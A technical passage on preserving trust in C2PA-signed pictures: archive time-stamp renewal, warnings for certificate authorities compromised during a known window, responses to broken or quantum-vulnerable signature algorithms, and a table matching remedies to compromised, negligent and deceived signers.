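An archive can collect evidence about a signature while that evidence is still reliable. In C2PA, the archive can attach an "update manifest", which adds information without changing the picture. The manifest can include a new time-stamp for the original signature and a response from the CA about whether it had revoked the certificate.

The archive has to act quickly, because the new time-stamp must also fall within the signing certificate's validity period. For a picture signed with a 90-day certificate, the archive may have only a few weeks. A time-stamp added ten years later will not replace an original time-stamp that has failed.

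Long-term formats for signed PDFs avoid this limit by making each new time-stamp cover the older ones as well as the document. Suppose a TSA time-stamped a signed photograph in 2026, and in 2030 an archive got a time-stamp from another TSA that covered the photograph, its signature and the first time-stamp. If a thief stole the first TSA's key in 2035, the second time-stamp would show that the first already existed in 2030, before the theft. The archive would repeat the process before the second TSA's certificate expired or its algorithm became weak.

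An archive could cover 10 million pictures with one time-stamp by arranging their hashes in a Merkle tree, as Certificate Transparency logs do, and time-stamping the root. Each picture would then need a proof of only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The organisational work is harder, because somebody has to keep time-stamping for decades.

C2PA already has part of what this would require. The archive's signature on an update manifest covers a hash of the earlier manifest, including its time-stamp. If a validator trusts the archive, the specification also lets it accept the archive's recorded results instead of repeating every check. C2PA would still have to add a rule for using this evidence to date the original signature.

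The shortcut is also risky because an archive that receives a forgery before anyone discovers the theft will record it as valid, and a later validator may repeat the mistake. Archives should recheck their collections whenever a signer fails. Renewal also doesn't help most private photographs, because no archive will look after them.

### Signed by a signer that later failed

Some pictures will remain doubtful. If an intruder entered a CA at some unknown point between January and March, nobody may be able to tell the honest February pictures from the forged ones. A validator that must label every picture either Trusted or untrusted will mislabel some of them.

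It could instead show a message such as "This camera maker's CA was compromised. Signatures from January to March 2027 are unreliable." A newsroom could then ask the photographer for the original file or look for other pictures of the event. A social network could remove the badge without suggesting that the picture was fake.

C2PA's frozen interim list is a precedent. The Content Authenticity Initiative says validators that still use it must distinguish its signatures from those under the new list. The specification also permits custom status codes, so a company could introduce such a warning before C2PA standardises it.

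C2PA would have to qualify its promise that content signed under the interim list will always count as valid under the older trust model. The promise is reasonable for certificates that have only expired, but not for one that a thief has used. A warning is also harder to interpret than a simple badge, and some people will ignore it or take it as proof of forgery. Validators should show the warning only for signatures from the uncertain period and continue to reject those known to be false.

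### When an algorithm fails

A broken signature algorithm would affect every signer that used it. If someone could work out private keys from public ones, they could sign as any camera whose certificate they had seen and issue certificates as any CA that used the algorithm.

Version 2.3 allows ECDSA, RSA-PSS and Ed25519 signatures. If one of these algorithms proves weak, C2PA can either deprecate it or remove it. If C2PA deprecates it, products stop using it but validators still accept it, which keeps honest pictures valid but also lets new forgeries through. If C2PA removes it, validators also reject all the old pictures signed with it. Neither option takes account of when a picture was signed. C2PA could add a cut-off date, but it would need time-stamps signed with an algorithm that was still secure.

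A large enough quantum computer could break all three kinds of signature, and time-stamps have to use the same algorithms. Archives would therefore need time-stamps with quantum-resistant signatures before such a computer existed. Validators currently ignore time-stamps whose algorithms aren't on C2PA's lists, so C2PA would have to add a quantum-resistant one first.

The deprecated list was still empty in version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues called the underlying cryptography "battle tested" and blamed C2PA's problems on how the specification uses it. Their assessment doesn't cover later discoveries, and C2PA should prepare before the cryptography is broken, because evidence collected afterwards would be much weaker.

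### Matching remedies to failures

Most of these measures help when a signer has been compromised, but fewer help when it has been deceived. A camera that signs a false picture uses a genuine key, a genuine certificate and usually the correct date.

| Remedy | Compromised signer | Negligent signer | Deceived signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date on the trust anchor | Works if the date of the break-in is known and time-stamps are honest | Works well if most earlier certificates were correct | Too broad, because it affects every product under the CA |
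| Mandatory revocation checks with data sent in advance | Work once somebody discovers the theft | Work for certificates known to be faulty | Work for a product with a known flaw, but honest pictures are lost too |
| Short-lived certificates | Limit how long a stolen key is useful | Let C2PA stop a product by blocking renewals | Stop new signatures after C2PA withdraws approval |
| Single-use keys | Limit the use of one stolen key, but make it harder to revoke a whole phone | Little effect | Little effect, because the camera gets a new key for each false picture |
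| Time-stamp inside the signed claim | Helps protect honest pictures from a false later date | Little effect | No effect |
| Second, independent time-stamp | Prevents backdating unless both TSAs fail | Prevents a company that is both CA and TSA from backdating | No effect |
| Renewed time-stamps in archives | Preserve evidence from before the break-in | Preserve evidence from before the CA's removal | Preserve the false picture's credentials too |
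| "Since-failed signer" warning | Covers the period when forgeries and honest pictures are mixed | Covers signatures that nobody can recheck | Useful if the maker knows which products and dates are affected |
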